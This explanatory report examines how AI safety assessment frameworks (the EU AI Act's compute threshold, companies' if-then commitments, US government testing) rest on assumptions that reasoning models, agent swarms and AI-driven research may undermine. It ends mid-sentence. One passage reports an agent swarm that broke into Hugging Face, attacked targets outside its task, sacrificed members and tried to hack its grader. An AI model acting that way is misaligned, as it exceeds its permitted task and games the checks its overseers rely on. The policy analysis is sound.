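# When AI outgrows its assessments: unanticipated paradigm shifts, emergency assessment and temporary moratoria

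## What AI assessments measure and what they assume

An AI safety assessment is a study of an artificial intelligence system that helps someone decide whether to build, use or release it. Developers, governments and independent organisations carry out these assessments, mostly on the small number of general-purpose systems that can write software, answer scientific questions and operate a computer. Every assessment rests on assumptions about how AI systems work, so a system can pass a test that was designed for a different kind of system.

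Suppose testers want to know whether a chatbot could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. They ask it two hundred questions, one at a time, and record a pass because it gets most of the hard ones wrong. A year later, the developer connects the same model to a search engine and laboratory-design software, lets it work for six hours on each request, and has forty copies check one another's answers. Someone then repeats the original test and gets the same score, which is accurate only for a way of running the model that nobody uses any more.

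### Basic terms

A model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, rather than on rules written by hand. Training adjusts these weights until the outputs improve, and it has two main stages. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the model, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, usually measured in floating-point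 operations (FLOP).

Inference happens when someone uses a trained model. For example, a person asks for a travel plan, and the model draws on what it learned in training to write one. Inference takes computing power too, and a model that works through a long chain of intermediate steps before answering needs more than one that answers at once.

People usually use AI models as part of a system, which combines one or more models with other software. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that runs models such as GPT-5. Developers also build scaffolding, which is software that lets a model plan, use tools and act on its surroundings. An agent is a system that uses these abilities to pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction. Deployment means putting a system to use. It is external when customers or the public get access, and internal when the developer's own staff use the system.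 A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability yet reached.

The best-known test is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. In red-teaming, testers search for inputs that make a model misbehave. In an uplift study, they compare how well two groups do at a task, one with the model and the other with only, for example, internet access. Most of these methods measure capability, or what a model can do. Some measure propensity, or what it tends to do when nobody pushes it toward a particular behavior, and others measure how well its safeguards resist attack.

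### The four parts of an assessment framework

An assessment framework is a set of rules for testing AI systems and acting on the results. The rules specify which systems testers examine, what they measure, what result is acceptable, and what happens when a system passes or fails. A yearly car inspection has the same four parts. Inspectors examine cars above a certain age, measure their braking and emissions, and compare the results with fixed limits. A car that fails must stay off the road.

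The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". *Article 51*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, defines these as models with "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and the European Commission can also designate models case by case. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the most advanced models at any given time may bring new risks because they push the state of the art. These risks include easier development of biological weapons and loss of control over autonomous models.

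A Code of Practice sets out the details of testing. The experts who chaired its drafting describe it, in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. Companies that sign it evaluate their models and compare the findings with risk tiers, which are measurable levels defined mainly by capability. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies choose how much risk to accept, but must do so in advance and so cannot loosen the limit when a launch is near. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must reduce it before continuing with development, sale or use. The Commission also has legal powers to restrict or withdraw a model.

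AI developers also set rules for themselves in frontier safety frameworks, published documents that describe how they will test their most capable models for severe risks and what they will do about the results. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, proposed the idea in 2023. Its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish such a framework and comply with it.

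Most of these documents center on if-then commitments, in which a company promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels, High and Critical. In biology, a model is High if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It is Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a new, highly dangerous threat, or could complete the engineering of a threat without human intervention once connected to the right equipment. OpenAI commits not to deploy a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development and commits to halt further development until it has specified adequate ones. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August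 2026), OpenAI reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and said this made its work on monitoring and containment during training more urgent.

If-then commitments were appealing partly for political reasons. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, argued that people who disagree about how fast AI will advance can still agree on what to do if a particular capability appears. Sceptics lose nothing by agreeing, because if they are right, no safeguards will be required. Painter, who is METR's policy director, had also seen companies hire more security and safety staff once managers understood that this work could delay the next model.

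Companies' commitments vary considerably. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies and conditions for halting development in eight. What a company commits to do can also depend on what other companies do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow unconditionally. Anthropic's reason is that the world might be less safe if a careful developer paused while others continued.

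Governments also test models before release. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, tests them by agreement with developers. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. Developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what a model can do and not only what it refuses.

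A newer American scheme, which President Trump ordered in June 2026, assesses AI models' hacking ability (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of cyber capability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides at what level a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together. The order sets no failing grade, and it rules out any reading that would authorise a compulsory licence. When officials completed the scheme in August, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the White House had not immediately disclosed the metrics or how anyone would report results.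 The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders know roughly what the government measures but not what result would concern it.

### Six shared assumptions

The European, corporate and American rules differ in legal force and subject, but all of them depend on assumptions about AI to work as intended. Six of these assumptions recur. The documents seldom state them outright, but they are implicit in what the rules cover, when tests take place and what counts as evidence. Some developers hold them less firmly than others.

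Regulators and companies often treat *training compute as a guide to capability*. The EU's FLOP threshold is the clearest example. Under Anthropic's policy of May 2025, a fourfold rise in "effective compute" (roughly, compute adjusted for better algorithms) was one of two signs that a new model might need a full evaluation. The South Korean company Naver also accepts the amount of computing as an indicator, reasoning that performance usually rises with size. This rule of thumb was sensible when they adopted it because, as Bengio and colleagues record, larger training runs had produced most of the previous decade's advances.

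Assessments assume that a model stays the same after testing. Otherwise, a report written before launch would be of little use for judging the product six months later. Companies do plan for change, but mostly for change that comes as a recognisable event. Google DeepMind repeats its risk assessment when a later version has meaningful new capabilities, and the Californian law requires a fresh summary for a new or "substantially modified" model. Under the Code of Practice, providers also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. Because ordinary use does not alter a model's weights, testers could expect every user of a version to get the same weights they had tested.

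Assessments also take a single model as the thing to examine. The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) is relevant to providers of certain models "and not AI systems". Evaluators may attach tools and scaffolding to a model during a test, and Microsoft's policy mentions a multi-agent setup, but the final verdict is on the model. One model can underlie many products from different companies, so it was efficient to examine the model once rather than each product.

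The timing of tests reflects a belief that *public release is the moment of danger*. According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, models used only for research, development or prototyping fall outside the Act's definition until they reach the market. The Code requires a full assessment before that point at the latest, and CAISI's agreements focus on the weeks before a launch. There are substantial exceptions. OpenAI's Critical level applies during development, Anthropic includes some internally deployed models in the risk reports it publishes every three to six months, and the Californian law requires regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Still, the dangers that first shaped these policies were novices building weapons and criminals breaking into computers, and these people could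 do little with a model until they had access to it.

Every framework that relies on capability tests assumes that *testers can bring out what the model can do*. In this work, called elicitation, testers train away the model's refusals, write better prompts, add tools and allow more computing time. The Code requires signatories to do this to a state-of-the-art standard. Painter explained that the case for a model's safety has usually been an argument from inability, which holds that a model that failed a dangerous task cannot do it. The argument is unsound if the testers did not get the best out of the model. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on capability, and EU lawmakers allowed in Recital 111, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, that people might understand a model's full range better after it reached the market. The assumption was still reasonable,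 because a developer has the weights, the computing power and the expertise, and most attackers seemed unlikely to extract what its own specialists could not.

An if-then commitment also needs time between the "if" and the "then", so it depends on the assumption that *warning signs appear well before the dangerous capability*. Google DeepMind (2025) builds its process on "early-warning evaluations" and applies safeguards before a model reaches a threshold. The Code's requirement of a tier that the model has not yet reached reflects the same expectation. In June 2025 the sequence ran as planned at OpenAI, which set out stronger safeguards for biology while its models were still approaching the High level. Test results gave some reason to expect such warning, because models could often do part of a task before they could do all of it. On METR's RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems meant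 to occupy a specialist for eight hours, the models of the time did about as well as human experts had done in their first two hours.

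## What makes a change in AI a paradigm shift

The phrase "paradigm shift" comes from Thomas Kuhn, a physicist turned historian of science. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he argued that scientists spend most of their time solving problems within an accepted way of working. Results that do not fit accumulate until the field eventually adopts a different one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* summarises this pattern as stable growth interrupted by revolutions. Kuhn also made the more controversial claim that theories from different periods are in some deep ways impossible to compare, which he called incommensurability.

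Some of this carries over to AI testing. Interpreting a test score requires background beliefs about the thing tested, so an old score and a new one may not be comparable even when they look alike. But Kuhn was writing about the natural sciences. In the broadest sense that the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes, a paradigm is the whole network of theory, values and goals that guides a scientist's work. An AI developer can change how its products work without anyone giving up a theory. A new AI technique can also invalidate one company's tests without affecting another's.

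In AI assessment, a paradigm shift is a change in how AI capability is produced, acquired or exercised that makes false an assumption a named assessment framework depends on. Developers produce capability in training, a system may acquire more later, for instance by learning from its users, and people exercise it when they run the system. If a developer found a way to train equally good models with a tenth of the computing power, that would be a paradigm shift for the EU's compute threshold, because powerful models could then fall below it. It may not be a shift for a company that tests every new model regardless of size. A drawback of this definition is that changes will often count as paradigm shifts when a rule is badly drafted. But anyone who claims a shift has to identify the rule and the assumption, so other people can check the claim.

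Ordinary scaling is not a paradigm shift. A developer who trains the same kind of model with five times the computing power is doing what regulators expected. A sudden jump on a benchmark does not qualify by itself either. If a model's hacking score doubles after the developer improves its training data, and the test detects the increase, the test has worked. A jump that skipped a framework's warning level would do real damage, but it would be a paradigm shift only if a change in method lay behind it. New uses of old methods are mostly routine. If schools begin using an existing grading program to decide admissions, regulators may need to add a use to a list, but they can still judge programs by their use.

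### General-purpose models and the EU AI Act

The drafting of the EU's AI Act is an unusually well-documented case, because the successive texts record what lawmakers assumed at each date. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), published on 21 April, based a system's risk class on its "intended purpose", as EU product-safety law does. Software for screening job applicants would face strict duties, while a spam filter would not. The Commission called its basic choices "future-proof". To allow for change, the proposal let the Commission add high-risk uses within certain areas and update the law's list of AI techniques.

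Neither power was much help with a model that had no particular purpose. OpenAI had already released such a model in 2020, GPT-3, which could do a wide range of language tasks. Yet Madiega (2023) noted in *General-purpose artificial intelligence*, written for the European Parliament's research service, that the proposal had no specific provisions for these models. One model could now underlie thousands of products, and the same chatbot could write a poem or rank job applicants. The assumption that a system's risk can be judged from the purpose its provider sets no longer held.

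Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, recalls that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit where Uuk heads European policy, joined others in raising the problem of general-purpose systems in a public consultation in August 2021. The first official response came from Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws. Its compromise text of 29 November, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), declared that these systems had no intended purpose in the legal sense, so selling or using one would trigger none of the law's requirements. Uuk calls this the earliest hint that such systems might need their own treatment, though the treatment it proposed was an exemption.

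France reversed course when it held the Council presidency. Its text of 13 May 2022 deleted the exemption and placed some duties on providers of general-purpose systems that others might use for high-risk purposes, according to Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022). Governments agreed on a joint position on 18 November, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations*. OpenAI launched ChatGPT twelve days later, on 30 November, and ministers formally adopted the position on 6 December. By then, Uuk writes, governments had agreed that providers of general-purpose systems should have certain obligations.

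ChatGPT surprised EU legislators, as Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) describe in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, but it did not surprise them all equally. The Parliament had more left to do. In February 2023 Dragos Tudorache, one of the members drafting the law, said that generative AI was "not going to be covered" in depth. Reuters' *Behind EU lawmakers' challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI* (2023) describes how Tudorache and a few colleagues then worked out rules for "foundation models" in eleven days that April. The full Parliament approved its version in June by 499 votes to 28. In the final talks that December, France, Germany and Italy pressed for codes of conduct instead, but Agence Europe judged that the Parliament's approach had prevailed.

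The later dates, from the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the Parliament's records and Uuk's chronology, give the lag behind ChatGPT's launch.

| Date | Step | Months after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts rules for foundation models | 6½ |
| 9 December 2023 | Parliament and Council reach a deal | 12 |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 20 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin | 32 |
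| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce them | 44 |
| 2 August 2027 | Models sold before August 2025 must comply | 56 |

Enforcement thus came 44 months after ChatGPT's release and five years after the consultation in which critics had pointed out the gap. Negotiators needed a year to agree on the rules, but 24 of the 44 months were waiting periods that lawmakers wrote into the Act.

Uuk concludes that the law adapted, contrary to critics who say regulators are always one product behind. This is a fair description of the text, but the EU was also lucky in its timing. The bill was still under negotiation, so adding a chapter took only an amendment. If the 2021 draft had already been law, the EU would have had to reopen it.

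### Three senses of "unanticipated"

When people call a shift unanticipated, they may mean that it was *unforeseen*, because nobody predicted it; *unwritten*, because researchers predicted it but the rules left it out; or *untestable*, because the rules name the danger but nobody has a good method for measuring it. Better forecasting might help with unforeseen shifts, but it would have done little for the EU, where the forecast had been available in a consultation response since 2021.

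The table applies the definition to six changes that people often describe as paradigm shifts. The last column is a judgement, and a few entries could reasonably be reversed.

| Change | Assumption it makes false | In use by late 2026? | Unanticipated how? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose chatbots (ChatGPT, 2022) | Intended purpose shows how risky a system is | Yes | Unwritten |
| Reasoning models (2024) | Training compute is a guide to capability | Yes | Unwritten |
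| Large groups of cooperating agents | A single model is the thing to examine | Yes | Untestable |
| Systems that keep learning after release | A model stays the same after testing | Partly | Unwritten |
| Reasoning in internal states instead of text | Testers can bring out what a model can do | Mainly in experiments | Unwritten |
| AI doing AI research | Release is the moment of danger, and warnings come early | Yes | Untestable |

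Reasoning models work through many intermediate steps before they answer, so part of their ability comes from computing power used after training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the move to such models was worth a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, at a much higher running cost. Researchers had anticipated something like this in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson and colleagues, 2023), which the 2025 paper builds on.

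An incident that became public in July 2026 suggests that a group of agents is more than a new use of existing models. According to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to its task, sacrificed individual members for the group's success and tried to hack the "grader" that scored its work. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, also reports similar but less severe incidents at other companies, including Anthropic. A lone agent cannot sacrifice a member for the group, so a test of one agent cannot reveal this behaviour. The EU's rules name loss of control as a risk, and the Code of Practice expects providers to consider the software into which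 a model will foreseeably be built. However, each assessment still judges a single model, and a provider can hardly foresee every group that its customers' agents might form.

Whether a system that keeps learning counts as a paradigm shift depends on what changes as it learns. Many products already save notes about a user between sessions, which can alter their behaviour without changing the model's weights. A model whose weights changed with every day's use would be a much bigger problem, because the version that testers examined would soon no longer exist. Updating weights this way was not yet normal for leading models in late 2026.

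Models that reason in internal states show why the definition refers to a framework. Today's reasoning models write out at least some of their intermediate steps in words, and testers can read these for signs that a model is holding back. A model that did the same work in long strings of numbers might give identical answers but leave testers nothing to read. This would badly weaken a framework that relies on reading the steps, but would not affect one that scores only final answers.

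AI that does AI research strains two assumptions, because the speed-up happens inside the company, before any release, and shortens the time between a warning sign and the capability itself. Amodei writes that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly builds the next generation of AI. This is one executive's judgement, though Amodei offers it as a reason to slow down, which is not obviously promotional. Tests such as RE-Bench can measure how well a model does on research tasks, but not how much faster a whole laboratory is moving.

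Four of the six cases are unwritten, two are untestable and none is unforeseen. The lack of unforeseen cases is only weak evidence that they are rare, because the list covers only changes that people already discuss. Even so, unwritten changes are probably the most common kind, because researchers can easily speculate about many futures, while lawmakers have to choose a few, define them and get a majority to agree. Tudorache's remark in February 2023 fits this explanation well. ChatGPT was already famous, but he still considered generative AI "another discussion", for some other text.

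### Is AI progress too continuous for paradigm shifts?

A sceptic might say that AI improves gradually and that people pick out the turning points afterwards. There is decent evidence for gradual improvement. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) quotes a 2013 study by Katja Grace, which found that algorithms in fields such as chess, Go and physics simulation mostly improved in small steps, "forming a relatively smooth curve on the scale of years". *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, concludes from the evidence that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for AI tasks about once a year.

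To find the source of these gains, Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models, undid one well-known improvement at a time, and measured how much more computing power the models then needed to perform equally well. Most improvements reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together reduced it by less than a factor of ten. An earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, so most of that gain must have come from other sources.

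Gundlach and colleagues attribute much of the efficiency gain they could reconstruct to the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, which appeared in 2017 and underlies modern language models. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. It reached an easy performance target with about 8 times less computing power than the LSTM, and a harder one with 29 times less. If the trend continued up to the amounts of computing power used in 2023, early Transformers would have a 352-fold advantage, but this is a long extrapolation, since the study's largest model had only 29 million weights. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data added a factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes make up 88% of the reconstructed gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, and the researchers conclude that progress is more "punctuated" than smooth trends imply. Their analysis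 stops at 2023 and leaves out reasoning models and agents.

These results also give the sceptic some support. The gains from a single invention in 2017 grew a little each year as companies bought more computing power, so an abrupt change in method can produce a smooth curve. An important invention may therefore look modest in small experiments, and researchers may not recognise its importance until someone has spent a great deal of money on it.

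*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding and offers a simple model of it. Economists usually write capability as C = A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. The paper's extreme alternative is C = min(A, T) × T, in which good algorithms are useless without enough compute to exploit them. If A is 100 and T is 10, C is 100. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing, but if T then rises to 100, C jumps to 10,000. The paper also suggests that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scales because companies were scaling up. In that case, the pattern partly reflects which algorithms researchers were looking for, and it may not hold if compute becomes scarce.

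Regulators do not need to wait for this dispute to end, because gradual change can also make assessments outdated. If AI's share of a company's research grew smoothly from a tenth to nine tenths, no single month would look like a revolution, but a risk report every three to six months, once frequent enough, would become far too infrequent.

The sceptic's other point, that shifts are visible only afterwards, applies more to inventions than to rules. Few people in 2017 could have known how much the Transformer would matter. But by August 2021, general-purpose models were already on the market. Anyone who compared them with the draft could see that it had no category for them, so the critics did not have to predict ChatGPT.

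## Training-compute thresholds after reasoning models

EU lawmakers chose training compute as the measure for identifying the few general-purpose models that might cause large-scale harm. American officials had chosen the same measure shortly before. Developers have since found several ways to make a model more capable without using much more training compute.

### Why regulators chose training compute

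Heim and Koessler (2024) explain in *Training Compute Thresholds* that a chain of correlations links compute to risk. Models trained with more compute have a lower loss, meaning they make smaller errors when predicting text. A lower loss tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk. None of these links is perfect, so Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

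Heim and Koessler still preferred training compute to the alternatives, largely for practical reasons. A developer can calculate the compute of a training run before it begins, from the size of the model and the amount of data. Regulators can therefore require precautions during training, such as protection against theft, before there is a model whose capabilities can be tested. Cloud companies that rent out chips can check the figure without seeing the developer's code or data. Compute also costs money, so a high threshold spares small firms. Heim and Koessler estimated that, at 2024 rental prices, the chips for a final training run would cost about $7 million at 10^25 operations and $70 million at 10^26.

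President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. California's SB 53 also uses 10^26 FLOP, while the EU AI Act uses 10^25. The American threshold was above every model then known, so officials would have heard about the next generation as it arrived. The EU's threshold already covered some of the leading models of the day. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) report in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that by the end of 2024, about 20 models appeared to exceed the EU's threshold and none was known to exceed the American one. Hooker (2024) objected in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that none of these policies explained why it used its particular number.

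### What the calculation leaves out

A common rule of thumb is that training compute is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens (small pieces of text) in the training data. For each token, the computer does about two operations per weight (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights.

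Take a model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training data, which is roughly what leading models used according to Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is below the EU's line. With the same data, a model would need about 111 billion weights to reach it.

Running the finished model requires only the prediction step, which takes about 2 × N operations per token. For this model, an answer of 500 tokens takes about 7 × 10^13 FLOP. If the model first writes out a chain of reasoning 50,000 tokens long, the compute rises a hundredfold, to about 7 × 10^15 FLOP. The rule omits some operations whose number grows with the length of the text, so the real figure is somewhat higher. The training compute is 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP in both cases. The developer could produce 900 million of the long answers before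 running the model had used as much compute as training it, so someone with a single difficult task can use a great deal of compute on it.

Using more compute at inference can greatly improve a system's performance. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind built in 2017. Its neural network had a rating of 3,055, about the level of a human professional, when it chose moves without looking ahead. Using the same network to guide a search through thousands of possible continuations raised the rating to 5,185, far above any human player.

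For language models, Ord suggests that multiplying inference compute by ten improves performance about as much as multiplying pre-training compute by five. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP could then perform like one trained with nearly 10^27 if run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute. Its training compute would be a tenth of the EU's threshold, but it would perform like a model trained with almost a hundred times the threshold. Ord concludes that this "threatens to break" the whole approach of using training-compute thresholds.

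The 10,000-fold example extends a rule of thumb a long way, and Ord cautions that many methods of using extra inference compute reach a plateau, beyond which more compute makes no difference. A model of GPT-4's generation given 100,000 times the usual amount might have been unable to use most of it. The gains also vary by task, and are largest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. But developers were quickly raising the plateaus. OpenAI had already shown its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model. The variation between tasks is not very reassuring either, because breaking into a computer is a programming task whose result is easy to check.

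Adding inference to the total would be hard because, as Ord points out, the present rules identify dangerous models, while a rule that counted inference would have to identify dangerous uses. The same model could exceed the threshold for one customer but not for another. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU's AI Act, the rescinded American order and Britain's emerging code of practice do not address inference. The paper lists twenty ways to monitor or control how people run models, and companies already sell or use the basic technology for fifteen of them. None would be adequate against a capable state running the model on its own machines.

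### The defence that compute is only a first filter

Hooker made the case about inference in July 2024, two months before OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model. Other parts of the argument were weaker. Hooker showed that small models often beat much larger ones. For example, Aya 23, with 8 billion weights, easily outperformed BLOOM, with 176 billion. But training compute depends on the amount of training text as well as the number of weights, so a small model trained on a great deal of text can use as much compute as a large one trained on little.

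Caputo, writing after o1's release, argued that nearly every major AI regulation in force or in draft assumed that bigger pre-training runs were the main source of progress. That assumption had made regulation fairly easy, because officials could roughly predict what the next model would do and had only a few rich companies to watch. If progress came from elsewhere, they might have to follow many more companies working in less predictable ways.

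Heim and Koessler had an answer to much of this. They proposed using compute only as an initial filter to pick out models for closer study. What the developer must do, including which safeguards the model needs, would then depend on capability tests. They compare this filter to US environmental rules, under which a certain concentration of a contaminant triggers a fuller risk assessment. The EU's law mostly follows this design, since a provider can try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk.

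Using a training-compute threshold to select models for further testing works well when a large model is harmless, because the tests clear it and the developer loses only some time and money. It works poorly when a dangerous model uses little training compute, as can happen with long reasoning chains, because a model below the threshold may never reach the tests that would have corrected the error.

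The Commission's power to designate models below the threshold could catch some of these, but Caputo doubted that it would matter much in practice. Officials cannot evaluate every general-purpose model, so they need a way to choose which ones to examine, and the FLOP figure is the only sharp cutoff in the law.

Heim and Koessler knew that pre-training might become less important, but they expected the change to be gradual and thought later improvements were unlikely to let a model skip several generations. They advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning typically added about 1 percent to the total and, apart from one small robotics model, never more than about 14 percent. By contrast, Recital 111 of the EU AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. This has turned out to be the safer choice, because compute still counts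 toward the total if a developer shifts it from pre-training to reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards a model for good results.

The strongest argument for the filter is that there is no better one. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), compute and cost "may be the only tenable proxy" until governments have agencies that can evaluate AI systems well. The paper adds that a mistake matters little if a developer only has to register a model. That is a reason to combine a low threshold with light duties. The EU's threshold triggers requirements for evaluations, incident reports and security, so lowering it would be expensive for the companies newly included.

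### Distillation and cheaper training

Developers can also stay below a compute threshold through distillation, in which they train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The student can acquire much of the teacher's ability with far less compute. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators allow for savings of up to about tenfold when a developer reuses a model in this and similar ways. By that estimate, a student trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP could match a model that would otherwise have needed 2 × 10^25. They found that neither the EU's law nor the American order made clear how to count distillation when the teacher is itself below the threshold. Their list of loopholes also includes heavy fine-tuning, enlarging an existing model and using more compute for inference. They caution that the estimates of savings come from experiments designed for other purposes.

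Ordinary progress in algorithms has a similar effect even if no developer is trying to avoid the rules. If the compute required halves every year, as in the *GATE* estimate, a model that needed 10^25 FLOP when the AI Act entered into force would have needed only 2.5 × 10^24 when enforcement began two years later.

The best evidence that this matters at the frontier is a disclosure by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, on 4 December 2026. He said the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP, some with considerably less. The news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (凤凰网, 2026) adds that these included models that had advanced the frontier. The figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pre-training, according to a forum thread, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A reply there points out that because McCandlish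 said only "most", Anthropic's very largest models may have exceeded 10^26 FLOP.

Most of the year's Claude models were therefore below the 10^26 threshold in California's SB 53, although rules that apply to developers rather than models can still cover Anthropic. McCandlish also said that a 10^26 threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June it has recommended 10^25. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. That makes the recommendation more credible than if the burden fell mainly on rivals.

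Other researchers want to raise the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a proposal to set the EU's at 10^26 FLOP because training runs have been growing so fast. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 would exceed 10^26. Officials might struggle to supervise so many. The two proposals address different errors, and a fixed threshold can produce both at once. It can cover dozens of outdated or harmless models while missing an efficient new one that is more dangerous than any of them.

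### Limits based on perplexity

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different number. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. At each point in the text, testers record the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

loss = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

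Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. If a model gives every correct token a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2, as though it were always choosing between two equally likely options.

OpenAI published loss figures for models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on the company's own unpublished code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026). If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 had a perplexity of 2.7. Models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, or a perplexity of 2.1, according to *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026). Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects more transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. Under the proposal, quoted at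 length in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), developers would agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross the first limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour to a specified standard.

Perplexity has a great advantage over compute because it reflects better algorithms. If a better algorithm trains an equally good model with less compute, the compute figure falls but perplexity stays the same. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considered perplexity much better than compute alone for this reason.

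Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, used the published data to calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. In early 2025, Ord and Caputo both took seriously reports that progress from pre-training was stalling, but OpenAI's figures show that it was not. Pre-training is still a major source of progress, but Anthropic's disclosure means that regulators cannot judge that progress from the amount of compute alone.

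Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as the basis for a limit. The most basic is that pre-training loss describes a model before reinforcement learning, the stage in which it learns to solve scientific problems and write code. Kaplan compared the loss of several models with their scores on a capability index that Anthropic maintains. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces the figures, which include these:

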